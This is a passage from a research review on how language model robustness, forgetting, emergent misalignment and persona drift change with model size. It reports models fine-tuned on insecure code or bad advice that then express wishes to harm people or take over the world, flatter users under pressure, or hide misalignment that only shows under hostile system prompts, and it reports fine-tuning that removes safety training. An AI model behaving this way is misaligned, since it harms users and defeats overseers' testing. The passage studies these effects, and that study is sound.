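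The average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is high, because an interaction that shrank to less than a quarter of its size would score about that much. Larger models were more stable mainly in interactions among a few words, while interactions among many words were nearly as unstable as in smaller models. In the cases Qin and colleagues examined, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer to both prompts.

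Sadrieh relies on earlier work for the opposite view, including a study of Llama-2-chat by Cao and colleagues (2024). Average performance rose between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, but the standard deviation across wordings also rose, from 0.133 to 0.156. The larger model's performance differed by 45 points between the best and worst wordings.

The choice of measure could explain much of this. A model that does badly with every wording has a small spread because its scores have little room to fall. If Llama-2-chat's average performance had risen from 0.30 to 0.45 (invented figures), its spread would have grown in absolute terms but shrunk from 44% of the average to 35%. The gap between the best and worst wordings also depends on a single bad prompt, while Qin and colleagues average over many pairs.

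Spread in accuracy can miss changes too. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with each of two wordings, but gets a different 20 wrong each time. The spread is zero, yet 40 questions have switched between right and wrong. Sadrieh's own experiments suggest that this matters in practice. In four models, the effect of a wording depended mostly on the question it came with, and this interaction accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples.

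The studies also used different models and prompts. The Llama-2-chat figures compare two models from one 2023 family, while Qin and colleagues looked for a trend within several series. They mostly changed letter case and separators, but found the same trend when they paraphrased prompts and reordered instructions. Their measure also tracked the consistency of the models' answers, so the difference between looking inside a model and looking at its output doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

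Sensitivity can fall with size and still be large at 70 billion parameters, so the two positions are closer than they seem. The evidence for an average decline is stronger, since it covers far more models. But an operator who must choose one wording cares about the worst case, so the Llama-2-chat result is still a reason to test several wordings on a large model.

### Pressure from the user

Another way to change a prompt is to add the user's opinion. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 770 claims from two US climate assessments and asked them to rate the scientific confidence in each as very high, high, medium or low. In some versions of the prompt, the user pressed for a rating at the wrong end of the scale, for instance by claiming that several researchers disagreed with the correct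 rating.

When the prompt contained no supporting evidence, this appeal to authority cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 50.5% to 7.4%. Qwen2.5-0.5B fell to zero, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 36%. The effect varied less consistently with size in Gemma-3. The 1B and 4B models fell to zero and the 12B model scored 26.9%, but the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 54.2% with or without the pressure.

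The smallest model's steady answers probably don't show robustness. In the assessments, 53.9% of the claims are rated "high", so a model could score about 54% by giving that answer nearly every time. If the smallest model did this, the user's objections didn't change its answers because most of the prompt didn't affect them. A model has to be able to interpret an objection before the objection can change its answer, so fragility could rise with size before it falls.

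Koneru and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested nine open models, including one with 70 billion parameters. They wrote each situation in eight versions, in which the user might sound confident, upset or eager for reassurance, and recorded whether the model sided with the user. Their score is the share of pairs of versions that received different judgements. Eight versions make 28 pairs, so if the model changes its judgement in just one version, 7 pairs differ and the score is 0.25.

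Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest average score, but one large model isn't enough to establish a trend. Scores varied widely among models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues call their analysis of size exploratory. A low score isn't always good, because a model that flatters the user in all eight versions scores zero.

### Errors placed in the reasoning

Models often continue work they did not begin, such as a calculation from another program. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. The researchers compared accuracy after correct steps with accuracy after altered ones, using 100 problems for each of five types of alteration.

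A wrong sum in the earlier steps hurt small models most. Ministral 3B fell from 80% correct to 22%, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 96% to 61%, while Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, lost only 3 points. Given 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o mini halved 54 and gave the wrong answer. Given a similar slip in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and recalculated. Even Ministral 3B could usually finish a correct solution, so the difference seems to be whether a model checks the earlier steps.

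Among the largest open models, size no longer predicted the loss well. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, lost 5 points, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, lost 6, and Mistral Large, with 675 billion, lost 8. These models use only part of their network for each token, so total size may be the wrong number to compare.

Changing the units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered Ministral 3B's score by 33 points and still lowered GPT-5.2's by 8 and Qwen3's by 7. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct, because many questions didn't specify a unit. Leaving out steps or adding irrelevant ones barely affected the larger models. Attributing a false equation to the problem's author lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 17 points, but the average drop across all models was only 3.

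Aravindan and Kejriwal use straight-line fits to summarise the effect of model size. With each tenfold increase in parameters, the share of their accuracy that models kept when given a wrong sum rose by about 0.19. The increase was 0.07 for changed units, 0.03 each for the false equation and missing steps, and 0.01 for irrelevant steps.

The lines depend partly on guessed sizes, because the makers of several closed models don't publish them. Aravindan and Kejriwal put small, medium and large commercial models at 500 billion, 1.2 trillion and 2 trillion parameters. They argue that errors in these guesses matter little on a logarithmic scale. But the whole scale, from 3 billion to 2 trillion, covers less than three tenfold steps, so a guess that is ten times too high would move a model more than a third of the way across it. The open models alone show the direction of the trend for wrong sums,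 so the direction doesn't depend on the guesses, but the exact slopes do.

### Damaged weights

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, altered individual bits in the stored weights of open Qwen and DeepSeek models and report that smaller models were more susceptible. Their abstract is unclear on this point because it also describes a negative correlation between size and robustness, which would mean the opposite. The first reading fits better with Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on Pythia, where losing one neuron mattered much less in a larger model. Yan and colleagues looked for the bits that would do the most harm, so it would be risky to infer much about chance memory faults from their results.

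### Inconsistent answers

A model can also give different answers when nobody has disturbed it, because chance enters the choice of each word. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error comes from this inconsistency. They split the error into bias, which is how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. For numerical answers y with mean ȳ and a correct answer t:

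average of (y − t)² = (ȳ − t)² + average of (y − ȳ)²

Error-incoherence is the variance (the last term) divided by the total. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A small model answers 4 half the time and 8 the other half. Its mean is 6, so the squared bias is 16, the variance is 4 and the total error is 20. A larger model answers 8 half the time and 10 the other half. Its mean is 9, so the squared bias and the variance are both 1 and the total error is 2. The larger model's error is a tenth of the smaller one's, and its answers are less scattered. Yet error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, rises from 20% to 50% because squared bias falls faster than variance.

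Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size.

They also saw the second pattern in a toy setting. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate an optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As in the worked example, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned to aim for that point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

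Hägele and colleagues take this as a hint that very capable systems may fail erratically more often than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. The measure is a weak basis for that conclusion. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has an error-incoherence of zero, but that doesn't mean it is pursuing a goal. And because the measure is the share of error that comes from variance, it can rise while a system becomes safer in every way users notice. In practice, the measure is useful for choosing a remedy. Averaging four independent answers from the larger model in the example would cut its variance from 1 to 0.25 but leave its bias unchanged.

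### Direction with size by type of disturbance

| Disturbance | Sizes tested | Direction with size |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial text, classifiers (Howe and colleagues) | 7.6M to about 12B; 0.5B to 14B | Less fragile on some tasks, no better or worse on others |
| Adversarial text, harmful requests to safety-trained models (Howe and colleagues) | 0.5B to 14B | Steadily less fragile |
| Small changes to maths problems (Otmakhova and colleagues) | 8B, 70B, 405B | Less fragile up to 70B, then roughly level; negation remains hard |
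| Prompt format and paraphrase (Qin and colleagues) | 50 open models, including one of 72B | Less sensitive within a series |
| Prompt wording, Llama-2-chat (Cao and colleagues, cited by Sadrieh) | 7B, 70B | Slightly larger spread |
| User pressure on a rating (Koneru and colleagues) | 0.27B to 32B | Irregular |
| Social framing (Huang and colleagues) | 3B to 70B | Least sensitive at 70B, wide variation from 7B to 14B |
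| Wrong sum in a partial solution (Aravindan and Kejriwal) | 3B to 685B, plus closed models | Much less fragile, then roughly level among the largest |
| Changed units in a partial solution (Aravindan and Kejriwal) | 3B to 685B, plus closed models | Somewhat less fragile |
| Targeted damage to weights (Yan and colleagues) | Open Qwen and DeepSeek models | Probably less fragile |
| Repeated questions (Hägele and colleagues) | Language models and toy networks | Variance share falls on easy questions, stays level or rises on hard ones |

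## Further training across model sizes

Fine-tuning a model for one task, such as writing a company's invoices, usually changes it in other, unintended ways. The model may lose knowledge or some of its safety training, or start to behave badly on subjects that the new data never mention. Whether these effects are worse in large models than in small ones depends on which effect is measured and, even more, on the data.

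### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. In 2023, larger models seemed to forget more. For *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained BLOOMZ models with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters on five tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. After each task they measured the percentage drop from the model's original scores on general tests, then averaged the five drops. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the average drop rose from 9.5% for the smallest model to 18.4% for the largest.

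This is weaker evidence about size than it looks, because both models ended up at about chance on MMLU, where questions have four options and guessing scores 25%. The smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%. The largest lost more because it started with a higher score, as Luo and colleagues also suggest. On reading comprehension, which also has four options, the largest model lost a smaller share of its margin over chance (66%) than the smallest did (81%).

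Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, looked for a formula. The experiments used a single model, Llama 2 7B chat, and varied how much of it to train. The method was LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside each layer. For a layer with d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs, an adapter of rank r has

P = r · (d₁ + d₂)

trainable parameters. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in the layer itself.

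Forgetting rose with the number of parameters trained and the number of update steps, following a power law plus a constant. It also rose almost linearly with how well the model had learned the new data (R² of 0.95 for instruction data and 0.97 for recent news), so stopping sooner or training fewer parameters reduced forgetting but also reduced learning. The parameter count in this law is the number of parameters trained within a single 7-billion-parameter model, so the law can't be used to predict forgetting in larger models.

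Kalajdzievski measured how far the model's predictions had moved from its original ones, because test scores can hide change. In one run, accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, yet the model repeated its original answer on 67.2% of them.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, built their measure around individual questions. They count the share F that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and they count changes in the other direction separately. They then subtract the losses that lucky guesses would produce. With k options, accuracy a before training and a′ after it:

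F_true = F − (1 − a)/(k − 1) · (1 − a′)

The fraction estimates how many questions the model had guessed correctly, and the last term is the share it got wrong after training. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, but 15% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. The average score shows no forgetting. Lucky guesses account for 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, so the corrected measure is 15% − 3%, or 12%.

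They applied this to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using models that developers had released. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved a lot. In most kinds of training, forgetting fell slightly as model size increased. The exception was heavy reasoning training of models that could already follow instructions, where neither size nor any other factor explained the results well. Harmon and colleagues grouped supervised and reinforcement training together because both produced similar forgetting, which doesn't fit the common view that reinforcement learning causes less of it.

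Some of this forgetting may be a change in how the models format their answers rather than a loss of knowledge. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python, and others replied with a number when the test required a letter. A person reading these replies might have found the right answer in them.

So the early trend reversed, at least mildly. The two studies use different measures, but the difference in training probably matters more. Luo and colleagues trained their models on 100,000 examples from a few narrow tasks and never returned to earlier material, while developers usually mix many subjects. The model sizes also barely overlap. The models that Harmon and colleagues name have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and neither result covers models as large as 70 billion.

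### Elasticity

Safety training comes after text prediction and uses much less data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this makes safety training easy to undo. In their account, a model trained further tends to return to the behaviour it learned from the larger body of text, which they call elasticity.

Their argument treats the model as a compressor. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, by spending −log₂ p bits on a token to which it gave probability p. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. Suppose a model has to encode a trillion tokens of web text and a billion tokens of safety examples. Saving a thousandth of a bit per token on the web text is worth as much as saving a whole bit per token on the safety examples. A model with limited capacity should therefore favour the web text,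 and if a small third dataset disturbs it, the safety examples should suffer most. Ji and colleagues derive an inverse relationship between the size of a dataset and how far the model moves from it:

|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| · ΔKL₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the two datasets, and each ΔKL is the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. With the sizes above, the model moves 1,000 times further from the safety examples than from the web text. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more.

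The derivation assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together. In practice, the model trains on them one after another, which gives the latest data an advantage that the formula leaves out. The derivation also assumes a particular probability distribution over possible texts, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory.

They tested two consequences. One is resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour. To test for it, they saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on later ones' answers and later snapshots on earlier ones' answers. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered Llama models of 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, though in one comparison the difference was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training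 loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the losses may have been lower because the earlier snapshots wrote more predictable answers.

Rebound means that a model loses a behaviour faster under opposite training when the original training was more thorough. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off. An experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern.

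The evidence on size comes from three Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later, and Ji and colleagues conclude from this that rebound grows with size. They saw a similar change across snapshots of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. That result fits the theory more directly because the theory is about amounts of data.

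Larger models may also learn faster from each example, as Howe and colleagues found with adversarial training. They would then lose safe behaviour quickly even without a pull back towards their pretrained behaviour. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing how fast models of each size gain and lose safe behaviour. Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether elasticity increases with parameter count, and cost kept them from tracking it throughout pretraining and alignment.

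Fine-tuning can undo safety training in a large model. Kalajdzievski cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety behaviour of Llama 2 70B chat by training an adapter on harmful examples. Results from three small Qwen models can't show whether this was easier or harder with 70 billion parameters than it would have been with 7 billion.

### Emergent misalignment in small models

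A model that has lost its safety training complies with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly on unrelated subjects, even when nobody asks it to. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after training GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then produced statements that it wanted to harm people and take over the world.

At first the effect was hard to study in open models. In the clearest case, Qwen-Coder-32B trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* replaced the code with three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. After training on one of these sets, Qwen-32B gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, depending on the set, and over 99% of its answers were coherent.

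Every dataset misaligned all nine of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The headline misalignment rate of 40% did not come from the smallest model, and Llama-1B reached at most 9%. Misalignment and coherence both rose weakly with size. Misalignment also varied by model family. Training all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for one pass through the data produced up to 36% misaligned answers, while Gemma-3-12B needed three passes to reach 10%.

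A tiny change can produce the effect. An adapter of rank 1 on one layer of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 9.5% to 21.5% misaligned answers. This makes small models convenient for studying the cause. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on each of the same three kinds of advice. They looked for the attention heads, components that carry information between words, that contributed most to the misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in every copy. Restoring the original output of the top five cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the copy trained on financial advice, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the one trained on medical advice. It is unknown whether a similarly small number of heads would matter as much in a model a hundred times larger.

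### Insecure code and the largest models

Schreiber and Goldstein kept insecure code as the training data but got very different results. Of their twelve open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one. Across the open models and GPT-4o, the effect correlated with parameter count at r = 0.67 (p = 0.012), so size accounted for about 45% of the variation.

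They measure the gap between each insecure-code copy and its secure-code control. They need the control because fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model's behaviour less restrained. In a later test, DeepSeek's secure-code copy gave misaligned completions 22% of the time without any hostile instructions. Without the control, that much misalignment would have looked like an effect of the insecure code.

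Models that started out better aligned fell further after training on insecure code (r = −0.60). But initial alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure-code copy and the control copy (r = −0.15), which suggests that better-aligned models are sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

Schreiber and Goldstein describe a possible threshold at about 200 billion parameters, but the evidence for it is thin. The next open model below Qwen3-235B in their set has 120 billion parameters, so any threshold could lie anywhere between those sizes. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has 671 billion parameters and showed a significant effect in only one run, so size alone isn't enough to produce the effect reliably. GPT-4o's parameter count is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation with size may depend on the two strongest cases or reflect differences between model families.

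### How both results can be right

Differences in training data explain most of the gap between Ed and Anna, who found emergent misalignment in every model down to 0.5 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein, who found it reliably only above 200 billion. Training on Schreiber and Goldstein's medical advice misaligned even their 4-billion-parameter model. Ed and Anna turned to advice partly because insecure code had misaligned Qwen-Coder-32B but not the ordinary Qwen-32B. Both teams' results suggest that insecure code has little effect on most smaller models, while bad advice has a strong effect.

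Bad advice is also closer than code to what the tests ask about. A reader of Ed and Anna's post objected that going from bad medical advice to other bad advice is a much shorter step than going from code to advice. Ed and Anna replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is a long way from suggesting that someone murder her husband. They had also checked whether the training subject carried over into the answers, and 90% of the misaligned answers from the sports-trained model had nothing to do with sport.

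Schreiber and Goldstein's results give the objection some support. Of the twelve models that medical training misaligned, only seven also did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. So some of the apparent broad misalignment may be models applying what they learned in training to similar questions.

The two teams also set different standards for calling a model misaligned. Ed and Anna report the share of answers that were coherent and that a judge scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein require a statistically significant difference from the control in both runs. If a small model gave 9% misaligned answers and its control gave 7%, with 720 answers from each, the model would count as affected under the first standard but not the second, because the difference could be due to chance. But the difference in standards can't account for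 rates near 40%.

Finally, the questions differ. Ed and Anna used eight from the original study, whose authors had picked them after seeing them produce interesting answers. In that study, GPT-4o's rate was 20% on these eight and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Results also vary among the eight. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the insecure-code copy of GPT-4o scored 32 points below its control when asked for a wish, but only 2 points below when a user complained about a husband. A test with 240 unfinished sentences will include many that reveal little.

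Even with medical advice, a small model is a poor guide to how severe the failure will be in a larger one, because severity rose steeply with parameter count (r = 0.90).

### Extrapolating from too narrow a range

Schreiber and Goldstein discuss an experiment by Dickson and colleagues that found the opposite correlation. Among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones tended to be less misaligned (r = −0.63, p = 0.07). In Schreiber and Goldstein's own tests, DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, was the worst affected of all, although extending Dickson's trend would put it among the safest.

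The evidence for the trend was weak. The experiment had a statistical power of 49%, so it had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect of the size tested for. But a firmer result from models in the same size range might have been just as misleading, because effects in that range are small. Schreiber and Goldstein's own six models from 4 to 30 billion parameters had effects between −0.97 and 0.67 points on the ten-point scale, and the average was 0.04. A line fitted to numbers like these can slope either way depending on which models are included.

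Adding more small models would make the estimate of that slope more precise but wouldn't show what happens at 200 billion parameters. A researcher might learn more for the same money by using stronger training data. On medical advice, Chua and colleagues, whom Schreiber and Goldstein cite, found about 42% misaligned answers in Qwen3-32B and 0% to 9% in the 8-billion-parameter version. The range of model sizes is no wider there, but the effect is large enough to see.

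### Eight models and thirteen datasets

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on thirteen datasets, using the same training settings throughout. They tested eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with about 400 items each. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, because bad medical advice from a model trained to give it isn't emergent. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on good answers to the same prompts, and these models barely changed.

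Their score measures how much of the available room for misbehaviour the training used up:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. A rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.2, and so does a rise from 60% to 68%. This matters for deception, where the models' rates were already 46% to 70% before fine-tuning.

| Model | Average shift (Δ) |
|---|---|
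| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Domingues and colleagues find no clear relationship with size. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was slightly less affected than the 8-billion one, and the two Gemma-3 models tied. Ministral's high score may partly reflect damage to its abilities, since it also lost nearly 7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may be an artefact of its design. The adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism that the training did not change.

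These results show that between 4 and 70 billion parameters, the choice of model matters far more than its size. They don't rule out a threshold near 200 billion parameters, because the largest model has 70 billion. Each combination was also trained only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's experience with Llama-3.1-70B shows how much a second run can differ.

Training on insecure code seems to affect smaller models too. The eight models shifted by 0.18 on discrimination, although on average they gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, much as Schreiber and Goldstein would expect. Small models may seem unaffected partly because the tests ask about world domination and miss more ordinary harms.

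### Early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each open model every few steps during training to see when the misalignment appeared. With insecure code, it usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. They measured learning by how far the security score of the model's code had fallen. For example, if the score falls from 90 to 10 over the full training and is 16 after eight steps, the model has by then learned 74/80 of the task, or about 93%.

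Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last saved copy that did not differ significantly from its secure-code control had learned 93% of the task on average. Training could stop at step 8 of 40 in both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, with 93% and 100% of the task learned. In one Qwen3-235B run, it had to stop with 75% learned. These copies may still differ from their controls by amounts too small to detect.

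They had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default instead. This shrank the gap between the insecure and secure copies from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

Early stopping failed with bad medical advice. Misalignment appeared on average after 39% of the progress in training loss, and no model could reach 90% before becoming misaligned. Early stopping works when the harm appears after the model has learned the task, but here the bad advice is both the task and the harm. Kalajdzievski's finding that early stopping can't prevent ordinary forgetting fits this pattern, because forgetting grows in step with what the model learns.

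Stopping early may also hide the misalignment without removing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the stopped models hostile system instructions, such as to be evil. The stopped copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code copy (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). The stopped copy of Qwen3-235B did so 43% to 48% of the time across several such instructions, almost as often as the fully trained copy (52% to 53%) and about twice as often as the secure-code copy (21% to 27%). A developer who tested this Qwen model only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that early stopping had worked.

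## Drift within long conversations

Unlike fine-tuning, a conversation does not change a model's weights, but it can change the model's behaviour considerably because each message adds to the text the model processes. In instruction drift, the model follows an initial instruction, such as to play a nervous customer, less and less closely. In persona drift, it moves away from the helpful assistant character it learned in post-training, even if nobody mentioned that character in the conversation.

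### Attention decay

In an early experiment, Li and colleagues (2024) had a large model, Llama 2 70B, talk to a copy of itself and saw significant instruction drift within eight rounds, as Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*.

Li and colleagues suggested attention decay as a cause. A transformer computes a weight for each earlier token, which sets how much that token influences the next one, and the weights add up to one. As the conversation grows, the instructions at the top share that total with more and more text. Suppose the instructions take up 200 tokens and each round adds 300. If the model spread its attention evenly, the instructions would receive 40% of it after one round and less than 8% after eight. Real attention is far from even, so the actual decline could be faster or slower.

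They also proposed a remedy, split-softmax, which guarantees the instructions a minimum share of attention however long the conversation gets. It needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a commercial service can't use it.

This explanation gives no obvious reason for large models to drift less, since their attention weights also have to add up to one. But it covers only instructions given in the conversation. The default assistant character comes from training, so it can't fade in the same way, and persona drift needs another explanation.

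### Larger models and identity scores

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, tested whether a model's size affects how much it drifts. They used nine models, including Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, two sizes each of Qwen2 and Mixtral, and two GPT models. Two copies of a model took turns answering 36 personal questions from a 1997 psychology experiment, on subjects such as friendship, regret and death. Each model had 20 of these conversations without an assigned persona. The researchers used psychological questionnaires to measure changes in the model's identity, by which they mean its style and patterns of response.

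Larger models drifted more, and size mattered at least as much as model family. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B drifted most. Giving these two models a persona with a name, age and character didn't reliably keep them stable.

The larger models may have scored worse partly because they were better at inventing a human life and staying consistent with it. A model that answers a question about its mother by explaining that it is a program has little personality to change. Two of the ten main topics in the small models' answers concerned being an AI. The lists for the medium and large models had no such topic but did include mothers and either childhood or embarrassing memories.

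This result is hard to compare with others because questionnaires and behaviour can disagree. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models still answered direct questions in persona while their behaviour in free conversation moved away from it. Studies also use different baselines. Choi and colleagues compared each model with itself earlier in the conversation, while others use a second model, the same model in a fresh chat, or an ideal assistant. Some of the change may also have no consistent direction, since Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more scattered the longer a model reasons or acts.

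### The restoring-force model

Most accounts of drift assume that it keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level. They compared each model with GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the original goal in front of it. The divergence D at each turn is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. Their model of how it changes is

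change in D = a + b · D + noise

Here a adds a fixed amount to the divergence D each turn. If b is negative, it reduces the divergence, and the reduction grows with D. The two effects cancel when D equals −a/b.

If a is 0.6 and b is −0.3, the balance point is 2.0. Divergence that starts at zero reaches 0.6 after one turn, 1.02 after two, 1.31 after three and 1.94 after ten, covering 30% of the remaining distance each turn. If something pushes it up to 4, the next change is 0.6 − 1.2, so it falls to 3.4. A reminder of the goal that lowers a to 0.3 would halve the balance point to 1.0.

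Dongre and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with eight turns. A model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal style, while the user asked for a more conversational tone, then a personal anecdote, and so on. The fitted values were:

| Model | a | b | Settling point | Settling point with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
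| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.5 | −1.05 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | −1.43 | 20.4 | 17.6 |

Every b is negative, which Dongre and colleagues take as evidence of a restoring force. But b could also be near −1 without such a force. If b is exactly −1, the next turn's divergence equals a plus noise, whatever the current divergence is. Similarly, after a die lands on six, the next roll will probably be lower, and after a one it will probably be higher, but nothing pulls the rolls back towards 3.5.

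For the 8-billion-parameter model with reminders, the fitted b is −2.44, which implies that divergence would never settle. A divergence one point above the settling point would be followed by one 1.44 points below it, then one 2.1 points above it, and the swings would keep growing. An eight-turn conversation supplies only seven changes to fit, so none of these values is very reliable. The experiment does show that divergence didn't climb steadily over eight turns.

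The settling point is also a poor measure of drift, because a model that writes differently from GPT-4.1 will have a high divergence from the first turn. This makes it hard to tell whether size helped. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a lower settling point than the 8-billion one in the rewriting task, but the larger model had a higher average divergence (6.9 against 5.8) in a second test, where models played customers of a shop or an airline.

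Reminders worked better in that second test, where Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. This reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge's score for how well the customer kept to the role rose from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and by about half a point for the two smaller models. In the rewriting task, reminders slightly raised the 70-billion-parameter model's settling point, although with so few turns this could be chance. Another table in the paper lists far smaller divergences, including 0.25 for the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

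### Drift and reminders over 28 turns

Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, more than three times as long as the rewriting task. In each one, a model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, and the student spoke in half the turns. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Four judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54.

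Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28. About 8 points of that drop came by turn 8. The score then fell by about 2.4 points every four turns and was still falling at the end, so an eight-turn experiment would have missed most of the decline.

The restoring-force model would predict the slower decline after turn 8, but the score had to level off soon anyway, because at 2.4 points every four turns it would have reached zero within about 13 more turns. If it levelled off near zero, the drift would be bounded only because almost nothing of the student was left.

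Leins and colleagues point out that the two experiments don't strictly contradict each other. An airline customer hears about flights and bookings in nearly every message, which may serve as a reminder of the goal, while the student's friend never mentioned the assigned symptoms. They didn't test this explanation. They also averaged their main results over the four models, so those results can't show whether the larger models stayed in character longer.

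They also compared five kinds of reminder, some sent on a fixed schedule and others only when the score had moved by more than about 4.3 points.

| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two general sentences, fixed schedule | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two general sentences, when needed | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full persona repeated, fixed schedule | 35% | 13.2 |
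| Full persona repeated, when needed | 38% | 12.9 |
| Correction written for the latest behaviour, when needed | 87% | 18.9 |

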